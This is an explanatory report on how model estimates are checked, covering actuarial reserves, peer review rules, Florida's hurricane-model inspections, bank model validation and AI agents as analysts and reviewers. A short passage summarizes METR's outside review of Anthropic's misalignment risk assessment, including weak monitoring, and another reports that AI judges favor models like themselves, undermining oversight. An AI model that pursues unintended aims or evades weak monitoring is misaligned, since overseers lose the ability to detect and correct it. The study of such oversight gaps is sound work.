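An agent testing the reserve could begin with the two assumptions hidden in the formula. One is that the lapse rate stays constant. If 10% of policies lapse in each of the first five years and 2% in each of the next 15, the average is still 4%, and the reserve is 16.4 million instead of 16.7 million, so the assumption makes little difference in this case. The other is that lapses don't depend on interest rates, which matters more, as the earlier result from linking the two showed.

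Gao and Xiao designed a method of this kind after their 150 agents disagreed about the same trading data. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applies it to 324 finance papers. Agents reproduced each paper's main estimate, ran a grid of alternative analyses and counted how many supported the paper's claim about the direction of the effect. Running many analyses makes it easy to pick a convenient result, so an agent had to fix the grid before any agent estimated an alternative. The agents that prepared the data could not test the effect, and no agent could read published criticism of the paper.

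These precautions don't settle which alternatives belong in the grid. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) cautions that there is no "correct" set, and that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect. A grid can also be too small. Balaji and colleagues note that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 items from their agents' analyses into prepared categories, about a third did not fit. A grid based on those categories would have left that third untested. Agents may not suggest the missing alternatives if they all prefer the same method, as Gao and Xiao's did with trend lines.

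### What a stable answer does not prove

An estimate can be stable and still wrong, and rerunning the model more often won't reveal the error. In the cancer-trial forecasts, reruns typically changed a probability by about 2 percentage points, but every model was too pessimistic. Their average forecasts of completion ranged from 65.8% to 71.4%, while 75.4% of the trials were completed.

A model that is stable in one test may be unstable in another. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that models asked to pick out important genes gave very similar lists each time they received the same prompt, but different lists when the wording changed slightly. The two prompts also differed a little in emphasis, so part of the change in the lists may have been justified.

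A model's estimate can hold steady when irrelevant information is added and still be wrong. Language models, like people, tend to shift their estimates toward arbitrary numbers they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that models can resist anchoring when they are confident but wrong, and shift their estimates when they are right but unsure. A test that adds an irrelevant number may therefore measure confidence more than accuracy.

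A good forecast should also change when something relevant changes. A system that put every company's risk of bankruptcy at 2% would pass any rewording test, so testers need to add relevant evidence, such as a missed debt payment, and check that the estimate changes.

Some errors affect every version of a question equally. In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that the news covers surviving companies more than those that failed or left the market. A language model trained on such coverage could underestimate the risk of bankruptcy however the user phrases the question. Only 1.2% of the 164 papers they reviewed on language models in finance discussed the problem.

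## Peer review and inspection by outsiders

An actuary who has never considered whether policy lapses depend on interest rates won't test for it, but a colleague reading the same spreadsheet might. What peer review can achieve depends on what the reviewer is allowed to see, how independent they are, and whether anyone has to act on the findings.

A reviewer who receives only the report on the 16.7 million dollar reserve can redo the arithmetic and dispute the 4% lapse rate. One who opens the spreadsheet can also notice that the formula treats lapses and interest rates as unrelated. Only someone with the policy records could discover that the software had dropped every incomplete record before the actuary calculated the 4%. But a reviewer who works for the actuary may prefer to keep quiet, and an actuary who is free to ignore the review may do so. (Bank regulators want critics with enough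 standing to get a model changed, and call this effective challenge.)

### What the profession requires

The Actuarial Standards Board lets the actuary decide whether a review is needed, and the actuary can take the model's nature and complexity into account. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the UK professional body, expects more of its members. Its standard on reviewing work, *APS X2* (2026), requires them to consider a review and to be able to justify their decision.

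Canada has had the strictest rule. Every federally regulated insurer there must appoint an actuary to value its liabilities. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises these insurers, tells each one in *Appointed Actuary* (2023) to hire a second actuary to review that work.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada, until the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
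| Does there have to be a review? | No | Where appropriate and proportionate | Yes, in full every three years, with material changes reviewed every year |
| What does the reviewer see? | Not specified | Whatever the agreed scope requires | Any document the review requires |
| How independent is the reviewer? | Another qualified professional | Objective, and for "independent peer review" not otherwise involved in the work | Not a shareholder, a recent employee or a member of the appointed actuary's firm |
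| Who receives the findings? | Not specified | The actuary responsible for the work | The board's audit committee and the regulator |

The UK standard requires any review to happen early enough to influence the conclusions. An independent peer reviewer must have been capable of taking responsibility for the work, but does not have to be an actuary or work for a different company. The standard does not give reviewers the power to block a report. The IFoA, the professional body, warns in its guidance, *Review of Actuarial Work* (2026), that a junior reviewer may hesitate to challenge a senior colleague. It also suggests a further review when the reviewer has contributed so much that the work is partly their own.

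The IFoA studied how the standard was working in 2017 and 2018 and concluded that members understood it and were applying it appropriately. This finding is evidence that reviews take place, but it doesn't show that they catch mistakes.

In Canada the reviewer can't overrule the appointed actuary either, but the regulator, OSFI, reads the report and can appoint another actuary to value the liabilities. The reviewer must have experience of at least two unrelated insurers, to know how practice varies, and the insurer must change reviewers at least every six years. But OSFI does not require reviewers to verify the data, or to recalculate the results if the actuary's controls seem adequate. A reviewer could therefore follow the rules and still miss the dropped records in the reserve example.

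Canada is about to drop this requirement. The regulator, OSFI, says in its *Backgrounder* that peer review has raised standards and narrowed the range of actuarial practice since 2003, and that its cost now outweighs the benefit. The change applies to more than 200 insurers from January 1, 2027, though OSFI can still ask for a review. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) dates the announcement to September 2025. British Columbia's regulator, BCFSA, is dropping the requirement for the province's own insurers on the same day, according to its *Guideline E-15* (2026).

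The regulator may be right about the cost, but its explanation gives no figures for what the reviews cost or how many errors they prevented. A narrow range of practice is also weak evidence of accuracy. The long-term care insurers agreed fairly closely on their mistaken lapse rate of about 5%. A reviewer who knew the industry well would probably have found that figure normal.

### How Florida inspects hurricane models

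Peer review among actuaries requires that the reviewer can obtain the model. Reviewers could not obtain catastrophe models, which specialist companies build and license to insurers. Such a model generates many hypothetical storms, estimates the wind at each insured house, converts the wind into damage and the damage into insured losses, and averages the results. It contains judgments about how often hurricanes strike, how fast they weaken over land and how well a shingle roof holds. The companies treat much of this as a trade secret.

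In June 2000, the Actuarial Standards Board approved its first modeling standard, for actuaries who relied on catastrophe models. *ASOP No. 38, Catastrophe Modeling (for All Practice Areas)* (2021) extended the rules from property and casualty insurance to every area of actuarial work.

Florida chose inspection. In 1995 its legislature created a commission of experts to decide which models insurers may use to justify their premiums. An insurer that uses an accepted model in a request to change its rates may not adjust it. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) describes the procedure, which is now starting a new round:

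1. The company notifies the commission by November 1, 2026, and submits a document explaining how its model meets each standard. Experts in meteorology, statistics, engineering, actuarial science and computing must certify it.
2. A team of outside specialists in the same five fields looks for gaps in the document, and the commission meets in January 2027 to decide what the company has to correct.
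3. The team sends the company a detailed letter listing the issues it wants to discuss.
4. Between January and April, the team visits the company and examines the model.
5. If the model fails a standard, the company can propose a correction and ask for another visit. The team may comment on the correction but must not tell the company how to fix the problem.
6. The commission discusses trade secrets with the company in a closed meeting.
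7. The commission votes in public on six groups of standards between May and July. If the model passes them all, insurers can rely on it until the acceptance expires on November 1, 2029.

The team sees far more on site than most peer reviewers do. It can ask for code and data, including insurance claims the company has received since its last submission, and the person in charge of each component has to be available. The team also supervises live runs of the model, which the commission requires because a company could otherwise recalibrate its model just to produce attractive results for the review. During the visit, the team is supposed to observe how various assumptions affect the model and tell the commission which parts are sensitive.

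Little of this reaches the public. The company can remove trade secrets from the team's report. It also checks the reviewers' notebooks and removes any page that contains a trade secret, and staff keep those pages in a sealed envelope. At the closed meeting, the company hands out 18 numbered copies of its presentation and collects them before anyone leaves the room. The presentation must omit anything the company can't disclose under a contract with a third party. If a vendor had licensed part of the model to the company on such terms, the commissioners might have to vote without seeing the details.

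### What acceptance means

Under Florida law, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology decides whether models are "accurate or reliable," but the law defines neither word. It is the commission that defines an accurate model as one that meets the commission's standards, and it says accuracy can't necessarily mean agreement with known facts. It defines a reliable model as one that gives statistically similar results each time, without inherent or known bias. The visiting team's job is to verify information, not to judge whether a model is appropriate.

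These definitions are less evasive than they sound, because nobody can check a 1-in-100-year loss against experience. The standards also require companies to show how well their models reproduce the insured losses of past hurricanes. But models that pass such tests can still project different losses. Insurance Journal (2024) quotes experts who put the differences between models used in Florida at up to 50% of projected losses.

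Suppose that two models pass the same inspection, but one projects average hurricane losses of $2,000 a year for a house and the other projects $3,000. The inspection gives a regulator no reason to prefer either. Until 2023 an insurer had to choose one model, and Insurance Journal reports that some in the industry complained this could skew rate requests. A law passed that year lets insurers average two or more. The average here is $2,500, which limits the error if one model is badly wrong, but it doesn't show whether the $1,000 gap comes from how the models treat the number of storms, the strength of the wind or the condition of the roofs.

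This kind of review also depends on who is available to do it. In November 2025, five of the commission's twelve seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer system design. The visiting team's eleven members covered all three fields, but they only advise the commissioners and do not vote.

### Machine learning in catastrophe models

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology first covered AI in its 2025 standards. A company must document its policy on AI, the kinds of AI model it uses, their purposes, the data and training procedures, and how it measures their effectiveness. A separate standard covers AI that helps to write the risk model's software. The commission has added a similar standard on AI use for flood models.

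No hurricane model has undergone review under these rules yet, because the first visits begin in January 2027. But the commission had already identified an issue with AI at a January 2025 meeting, and before that year's visits the review team asked the makers of Impact Forecasting's model and Florida International University's public model to discuss it.

The AI standard requires documentation but doesn't set a test that a learned component must pass. Other standards partly make up for this. A company that used a learned predictor to estimate roof damage would still have to meet the rules on building damage, and the review team could watch the predictor run. But the team would learn much less from reading the predictor's code than from reading a conventional component's. The commission will also discuss the details of AI use in its closed meeting, so outsiders may learn little about what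 the reviewers found.

California adopted catastrophe models much later. Until the end of 2024, its insurers had to base the wildfire part of their premiums on past losses. The California Department of Insurance then allowed them to use wildfire models it had reviewed, and in summer 2025 it completed the first reviews, of models from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, objected that the models would remain black boxes to the public. Before the department had this review procedure, an insurer had already submitted a rate filing that used Z-FIRE, a machine-learning system from ZestyAI that scores the wildfire risk of individual properties.

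### A climate estimate that passed peer review

Academic reviewers, unlike Florida's, usually do not have to watch a model run, and a prominent estimate of the cost of climate change shows what they can miss. *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), published in Nature, compared weather and economic growth in more than 1,600 regions worldwide and estimated that climate change would make average incomes about 19% lower by mid-century than they would otherwise be (likely range 11% to 29%). The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used the results in the climate risk scenarios it published in November 2024, and its estimates of economic damage rose sharply.

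In *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) checked an earlier projection of economic losses from climate change by leaving out one country at a time. For most countries this made little difference, but without Uzbekistan the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. The economic data for Uzbekistan's regions contained errors, and the resulting jumps in output had distorted the statistical model's estimate of how weather affects the economy.

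A simple average shows how one country can have so much influence. Suppose that in 82 countries a hot year reduces growth by 0.5 percentage points, and that faulty data for one more country show a reduction of 30 points. The average reduction is then

(82 × 0.5 + 30) ÷ 83 ≈ 0.86

points, about 70% more than the true figure. A reader who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect any particular country.

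A second critic, Christof Schötz, pointed out that neighboring regions tend to have similar weather and economic fortunes. The analysis had treated them as more independent than they were, which made the range of uncertainty too narrow. This is the same kind of hidden assumption as the omitted link between lapses and interest rates.

Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and allowed for the connection between regions. Their central estimate fell only from 19% to 17%, but the range widened to between 6% and 31%. They considered the changes too large for a correction and retracted the paper in December 2025. By then the central banks' scenarios had been in use for about a year.

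Both problems got through peer review at Nature, even though the data and code were public. Outsiders used that data and code to find the errors. The check that exposed the Uzbekistan problem is simple: run the same analysis once for each country. But a journal's reviewers mainly assess whether the method is sound and the conclusions follow, and nobody requires them to rerun the analysis. Canada's rule for insurers has the same gap. Florida has the opposite weakness, because its reviewers must see the model run but nobody else can repeat what they did.

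### AI as a reviewer

AI agents are well suited to simple but tedious checks. An agent can rerun an analysis leaving out one country at a time, compare every formula in a paper with the code, and look for dropped records, for much less than an expert's time would cost.

There is good evidence that AI reviewers find real errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, derivations and calculations, in published AI papers that had passed human peer review. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes the checker reported and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. This figure doesn't show how many mistakes it missed. There is also much less evidence on how well AI reviewers question judgments, such as whether an insurer should link lapses to interest rates.

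A more basic difficulty is that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI whose work it reviews. Suppose that each of two reviewers overlooks 20% of serious flaws. If they do so independently, both will overlook

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of the flaws. But if the second reviewer overlooks 60% of the flaws that the first one overlooks, the figure is

0.2 × 0.6 = 12%

or three times as many. Each reviewer is just as good as before, but the second adds much less.

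*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 language models make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four possible answers, so two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

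*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Both studies used models that are now old. They also relied largely on test questions, and choosing among similar wrong answers is different from overlooking a flaw in a reserve calculation.

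The 2026 experiments with AI analysts come closer to that situation. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line, so another agent of the same kind would probably not have flagged this choice. A reviewing model from a different company might have flagged how trading volume was measured, because the OpenAI and Anthropic agents tended to measure it differently. Using a different company's model seems a sensible precaution, but Kim's results suggest it won't remove every shared error.

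Even a perfect reviewer can miss a problem if it sees only one analysis at a time. Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor reduced the effect of slanted instructions but did not remove it. Each analysis it approved could be defensible on its own. A reviewer would need to see the agent's instructions or its unreported analyses to notice the slant.

The professional rules don't yet treat AI as a reviewer. The UK standard defines a review as consideration by "at least one other individual", which most readers would take to mean a person. In its 2026 guidance, the IFoA describes a finance director who wants generative AI to take over checking data and setting assumptions in an insurer's quarterly valuation. The director expects to save on both doing and reviewing the work, because the AI "can be trusted" once testing is complete. The IFoA replies that the actuary remains responsible whatever the tool,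 and must decide as before whether a review is appropriate.

That answer keeps a person responsible but does not settle how useful an AI review is. By definition, an independent peer reviewer took no part in the work and has the expertise to have done it. A second copy of the same AI system could arguably meet both conditions, but it would have learned from the same data as the first. Human reviewers also share training and habits, but not to the extent that two copies of a system do.

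### An outside review of an AI developer's risk estimate

Outsiders have also begun to review what AI developers say about the risks of their own systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

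METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

Two people can agree on an estimate but disagree about why it is right, and their disagreement matters once circumstances change. Suppose a reviewer of the reserve rejects both of the actuary's assumptions and prefers a lapse rate of 1% and an interest rate of 8.3%. The reviewer's reserve is 16.6 million dollars, close to the actuary's 16.7 million. A report that recorded only the two totals would appear to strongly confirm the actuary's estimate. But if interest rates turn out to be 5%, the actuary's reserve is still 16.7 million,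 while the reviewer would want 30.8 million.

If the risk is low because of good safeguards, it may stay low when the next model is more capable, but if it is low because the models are limited, each more capable model needs a new assessment. Someone who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this difference.

Access also affected METR's assessment. METR saw examples that the public version of the report left out, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

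## Model validation in banks and insurers

Peer review usually covers one piece of work at one point in time, and the actuary is often free to ignore it. Model validation continues for as long as an institution uses the model, and validators are supposed to be able to get the model changed.

Suppose a life insurer wants to use the earlier reserve formula for all its policies. The actuary who built it tests it first, for example by checking that a higher lapse rate produces a lower reserve. A validator then asks whether a constant lapse rate is reasonable, tries a formula that links lapses to interest rates, and compares the assumed 4% rate with actual lapses. An internal auditor checks whether the validator was skilled and independent enough and whether anyone acted on the findings, but doesn't repeat the earlier work.

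According to the Financial Reporting Council, validation aims to provide an unbiased opinion on whether a model is adequate. In larger firms, a risk department outside the business unit that uses the model often validates it, and internal audit oversees both. In a small firm, the same team may have to build and validate the model.

### The US guidance for banks

For 15 years the main text for US banks was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, regulates national banks.) On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both versions divide validation into the same three components:

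| Component | What the validator examines | A question about the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | The design, data, assumptions and judgments, and the evidence for them | Why treat lapses and interest rates as unrelated? |
| Outcomes analysis | How estimates compare with what happened | Did about 4% of policies lapse each year? |
| Ongoing monitoring | Whether products, customers or markets have changed | Are policyholders behaving differently now that rates have risen? |

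The first component matters most for finding hidden assumptions. If interest rates barely change for five years, lapses may stay close to 4%, and the formula will pass both outcomes analysis and monitoring. Until rates moved, only someone who questioned the design would find that the formula leaves out the effect of interest rates on lapses.

What regulators call effective challenge requires expertise, independence and the standing to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC said in 2011 that banks shouldn't leave this to a model's users, because users tend to question results that hurt them, such as a risk estimate that forces them to sell, and to accept results that help them.

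Both versions treat judgment as part of the model. In 2011 the agencies told validators to make sure developers' judgments were well informed and consistent with published research and industry practice. That test would not have helped the long-term care insurers, whose 5% lapse rate was industry practice. The agencies also told banks to track overrides, in which staff replace a model's output with their own judgment, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs work. The Federal Reserve now asks validators to assess and document qualitative judgments along with other modeling choices. Both versions recommend evaluating expert judgment against actual outcomes when a model relies heavily on it.

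A bank must still validate a model it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The 2011 advice was to get evidence from the vendor about the model's design, tests and limitations, and to rely more on sensitivity tests and comparisons with other models. The bank should also compare the model's results with the bank's own outcomes. The 2026 text is similar but shorter.

In other ways the new guidance is looser:

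| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes |
| Who should validate it | Generally people who neither built nor use it and have no stake in the result | People with enough independence to be objective; rigor matters more than the organization chart |
| Spreadsheets | Especially prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet does not count as a model |
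| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

The change for spreadsheets could let a bank leave a formula like the reserve formula out of its validation program, because it is arguably simple arithmetic, even though the missing link in the earlier example was worth 1.4 million dollars. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook for examiners on model risk. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents.

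### Internal models under Solvency II

Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers since 2016, has the force of law. It requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Insurers can calculate this amount with a standard formula or, if their supervisor approves, with an internal model of their own. (The UK has kept a modified version of these rules.)

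An insurer with an internal model must validate it regularly. People independent of the model's development and operation have to compare its results with experience, test how sensitive the results are to key assumptions, and assess the data. They also run reverse stress tests, which start from the insurer's failure and work back to the events most likely to cause it. This can reveal a cause that nobody listed for an ordinary sensitivity test, such as many policies lapsing when interest rates rise.

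Each year the insurer must also explain its profits and losses using the model's risk categories. If it lost 50 million euros and those categories account for only 30 million, the other 20 million may come from a risk the model leaves out. US bank guidance has no equivalent requirement for models in general.

When insurers base an assumption on expert judgment, Solvency II also requires them to tell its internal users what the assumption is, how reliable it is and what its limitations are. This rule comes close to banning hidden assumptions, but it protects only users inside the company and works only if the expert recognizes the judgment as an assumption.

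### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

Less than ten months after the 2011 guidance came out, JPMorgan Chase approved a model that became the standard example of failed validation. The bank's chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. The bank measured the position's risk with value at risk (VaR), here the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in 20.

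In January 2012, trades by JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, even though its traders were adding to their credit derivatives position. The position eventually lost about $6 billion.

Part of the reduction came from a mistake. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet snags* (2013) reports that the bank found an error in a spreadsheet formula that had lowered the VaR. To measure how much a default rate had changed, the formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. Suppose the rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. The correct relative change is

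0.2 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 9.5%

but the spreadsheet gave

0.2 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 4.8%

so each movement looked half as large as it was.

A separate group at the bank reviewed the model before approving it, but asked for only limited back-testing. The reviewers knew that staff were copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never did. The employee who ran the calculations reported to the model's creator. The bank had also treated an earlier error as a one-off instead of looking for others.

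Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* describes an office under pressure to minimize its reported risk. That pressure helps explain why a formula error survived, though not why someone made it. Suppose a model contains 100 errors, half of which raise reported risk and half of which lower it. If traders complain until the bank fixes 80% of the errors that raise it, but the bank finds and fixes only 20% of those that lower it, the model will be badly biased even if nobody lied, because 10 errors that overstate risk will remain and 40 that understate it.

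Investors could not see the problem either. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* records concerns that the model change may have left the bank's disclosures inadequate. In April 2012 JPMorgan reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and revised the figure to $129 million.

### Default estimates at German banks

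In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used loan records from Germany's central bank to look for such problems across the country, because one case can't show how common they are.

From 2007, German banks could calculate how much capital they needed using their own estimates of how likely a borrower was to default within a year. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 of the largest did so. They moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and it had to validate the model annually after approval.

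This gradual switch allowed a good comparison. Suppose two banks lend to the same manufacturer. At one, supervisors have approved the model, so a lower default estimate lets the bank hold less capital. At the other, the loan is still under the old rules, and the estimate has no effect on capital. Both banks are estimating the same probability, so they should reach similar answers. But for the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital, which reduced the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

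The approved models also underestimated defaults. From 2008 to 2012, loans under these models had an average estimated default probability of 1.8%, but 2.1% to 3.0% of them defaulted each year. For loans still under the old rules, the average estimate was 2.6%, and 1.9% to 2.6% defaulted. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed 34.7 billion euros more capital for the loans under approved models, an increase of 76%. They also charged higher interest on these loans, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests that they recognized the risk when setting rates.

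The approved models were better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, so a validator who tested only the ranking would have rated them highly. But a model can rank groups of borrowers correctly and still underestimate their risk by half, as when it estimates default rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2% for three groups whose true rates are 1%, 2% and 4%.

Incentives explain much of the pattern. Estimates tended to be lower at banks that were short of capital, and the underestimation was largest for the safest firms, where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital. But the banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. The bias was larger for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it. Behn and colleagues therefore think the banks used the discretion the rules allowed, and do not accuse them of fraud. They also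 think the models became less reliable once capital requirements depended on them, but they accept that other explanations for the findings are possible.

Neither supervisors' approval nor annual validation prevented the bias in banks' default estimates. An estimated default probability of 0.4% for one manufacturer looks plausible on its own. The bias became clear when researchers compared several banks' estimates for the same firm, which a validator inside one bank can't do without the other banks' figures.

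### Trading risk when capital is short

Banks also use their own models to calculate VaR for trading, and regulators multiply the result by at least three to set a capital requirement. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected 497 quarterly observations of reported VaR from large institutions in the US, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. They counted the days on which losses exceeded the reported VaR. If the model is accurate, this should happen on about one trading day in 100, or 0.63 days a quarter, however risky the portfolio is.

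The average was 0.54 days, but it rose from 0.09 before the financial crisis to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. When a given bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more of these days in the following quarter, about twice the sample average.

To test whether weak banks simply had poor models that failed in the crisis, the researchers compared banks on either side of a regulatory threshold. A bank with up to four excess losses in a year faces no penalty, while a fifth brings closer scrutiny and can raise its capital requirement. A bank therefore has a strong reason to avoid a fifth excess loss but less reason to avoid a sixth, since much of the penalty comes with the fifth. Banks just above and just below the threshold probably have models of similar quality, yet those just above had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter. This comparison alone isn't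 conclusive, because excess losses may cluster for other reasons, but the link between low capital and excess losses was also stronger just above the threshold.

The researchers also found a likely method. When banks had less capital, their reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility, as if they had assumed calmer markets. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova similarly found that banks with little equity were less conservative in three choices left to them, which were the simulation method, the holding period and how many years of data to use. A validator could reasonably approve any one of these choices, because each is standard practice somewhere.

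Checking models separately can miss patterns across them. *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting* reports that banks gave their loans lower risk weights when their trading risk was higher, especially if they were short of capital. Who checks the models also matters. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) found that European banks had to increase their regulatory capital when a supranational supervisor took over.

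An employee who instructs an AI agent might gain from a low capital requirement, even though the agent does not. An agent that fits 100 models, like the agents Miao and colleagues tested, gives that employee a wider choice of defensible models. Validators, like peer reviewers, therefore need to see the rejected versions.

### Whether an AI model is conceptually sound

A validator can ask the developers of a machine-learning model to justify their data and training method, but not each relation the model learned. The Federal Reserve accepts that it may be impractical to evaluate the theory behind some models, and suggests using interpretability measures or comparing them with other models instead. However, comparison can miss a mistake that the models share.

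The Financial Reporting Council distinguishes two ways of understanding a model: directly, by reading its code and parameters, and indirectly, through tools such as partial dependence plots. An actuary who understands a model in neither way may fall short of the UK standard (paragraph 3.8 of the guidance), however accurate the model is.

Example 7 in the guidance, the car insurance case from earlier, shows how an actuary might choose between accuracy and understanding. The insurer currently uses a generalized linear model (GLM), in which a reader can see how much each factor, such as a driver's age, changes the expected claims. The actuary trains four more complex models and ranks all five by their accuracy on data kept out of the training:

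| Model | Accuracy (1 is best) | Understandable on its own | Explainable with extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model 1 | 1 | Low | Medium |
| Complex model 4 | 2 | Medium | Medium |
| Complex model 2 | 3 | Low | High |
| Complex model 3 | 4 | Medium | High |
| GLM | 5 | High | High |

For the last column, the actuary asks whether the model's most important factors, the interactions between factors, and the outputs all seem reasonable.

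The committee that must approve the model is used to the GLM, so the actuary decides that any replacement must be equally explainable. This rules out models 1 and 4, the two most accurate. Model 2 is more accurate than model 3, but explaining it depends more on imperfect extra tools. The actuary recommends model 3 because its extra accuracy over the GLM could be commercially valuable.

The reasoning is clear, but the example gives only the models' ranks, not how much their errors differ. If model 1's errors are 0.1% smaller than model 3's, rejecting it sacrifices almost no accuracy, but if they are 10% smaller, many drivers could pay the wrong premium because a committee preferred a model it could understand. Asking whether results "seem reasonable" also favors models that confirm what the actuary already believes, so a model that found a real but surprising pattern could be marked down.

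In Example 8 the insurer accepts a neural network. The network would replace the chain ladder method, which projects future payments on recent claims from the way older claims developed. The actuary considers the risk high because the network is complex, the decision makers don't know the technique, and important business decisions depend on the result. The actuary therefore:

- trains the insurer's Model Control Board in how neural networks work
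- gets separate reviews from an expert in reserves and an expert in machine learning
- records the random seeds, so that a reviewer can repeat the training
- tests the network on data it has not seen
- documents the open-source code and the choice of structure and settings

The board approves the network. These records give a validator many human choices to challenge.

The actuary then lets the network update itself as new data arrive, so the version in use differs slightly from the one the board approved. The actuary adds frequent reports to the board, automatic checks for bias and declining accuracy, a range of acceptable results, and a record of every update so that the insurer can restore an earlier version. The actuary also sets triggers for stopping the updates and limits on how far results can change before someone must review the model fully.

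Such limits are easy to get wrong. Suppose the insurer reviews the network if a monthly update changes the reserve by more than 2%. Twelve updates that each lower it by 1% would never trigger a review, but together they would reduce a reserve of 100 million to

100 × 0.99¹² ≈ 88.6 million.

The insurer therefore needs to compare each version with the one the board approved, as well as with last month's.

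### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, doubts that people usually have to choose between accuracy and understanding. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues roughly as follows:

1. When a decision has serious consequences, people need to see how a model works so that they can find its errors and challenge its results.
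2. An explanation added to a black box can't be completely faithful. If it matched the black box in every case, it could replace it.
3. An explanation that is sometimes wrong can mislead. If it matches the model in 90% of cases, the user doesn't know which cases are in the other 10%.
4. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and income, a well-built interpretable model is usually about as accurate as a black box.

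She concludes that nobody should use a black box for such decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. One of her examples is a short set of rules based on age, sex and past offenses. It predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

Evidence can test the fourth premise most directly. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of interpretable model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables of data and, after 68,500 training runs, concluded that there was no strict trade-off. But black boxes are improving. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced TabPFN, a neural network that clearly beat earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 records. A company that insists on an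 interpretable model may therefore lose little accuracy on many insurance problems, but it has to measure the loss on its own data. The premise doesn't cover images, text or weather maps, where an interpretable model of similar accuracy may not exist.

The philosopher Alex John London objected in 2019 that understanding how a model works may matter less than testing it carefully. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it worked. This is a better defense of AI hurricane forecasts than of a black-box model that sets a 20-year reserve, because the insurer will not see the outcome in time to correct the reserve.

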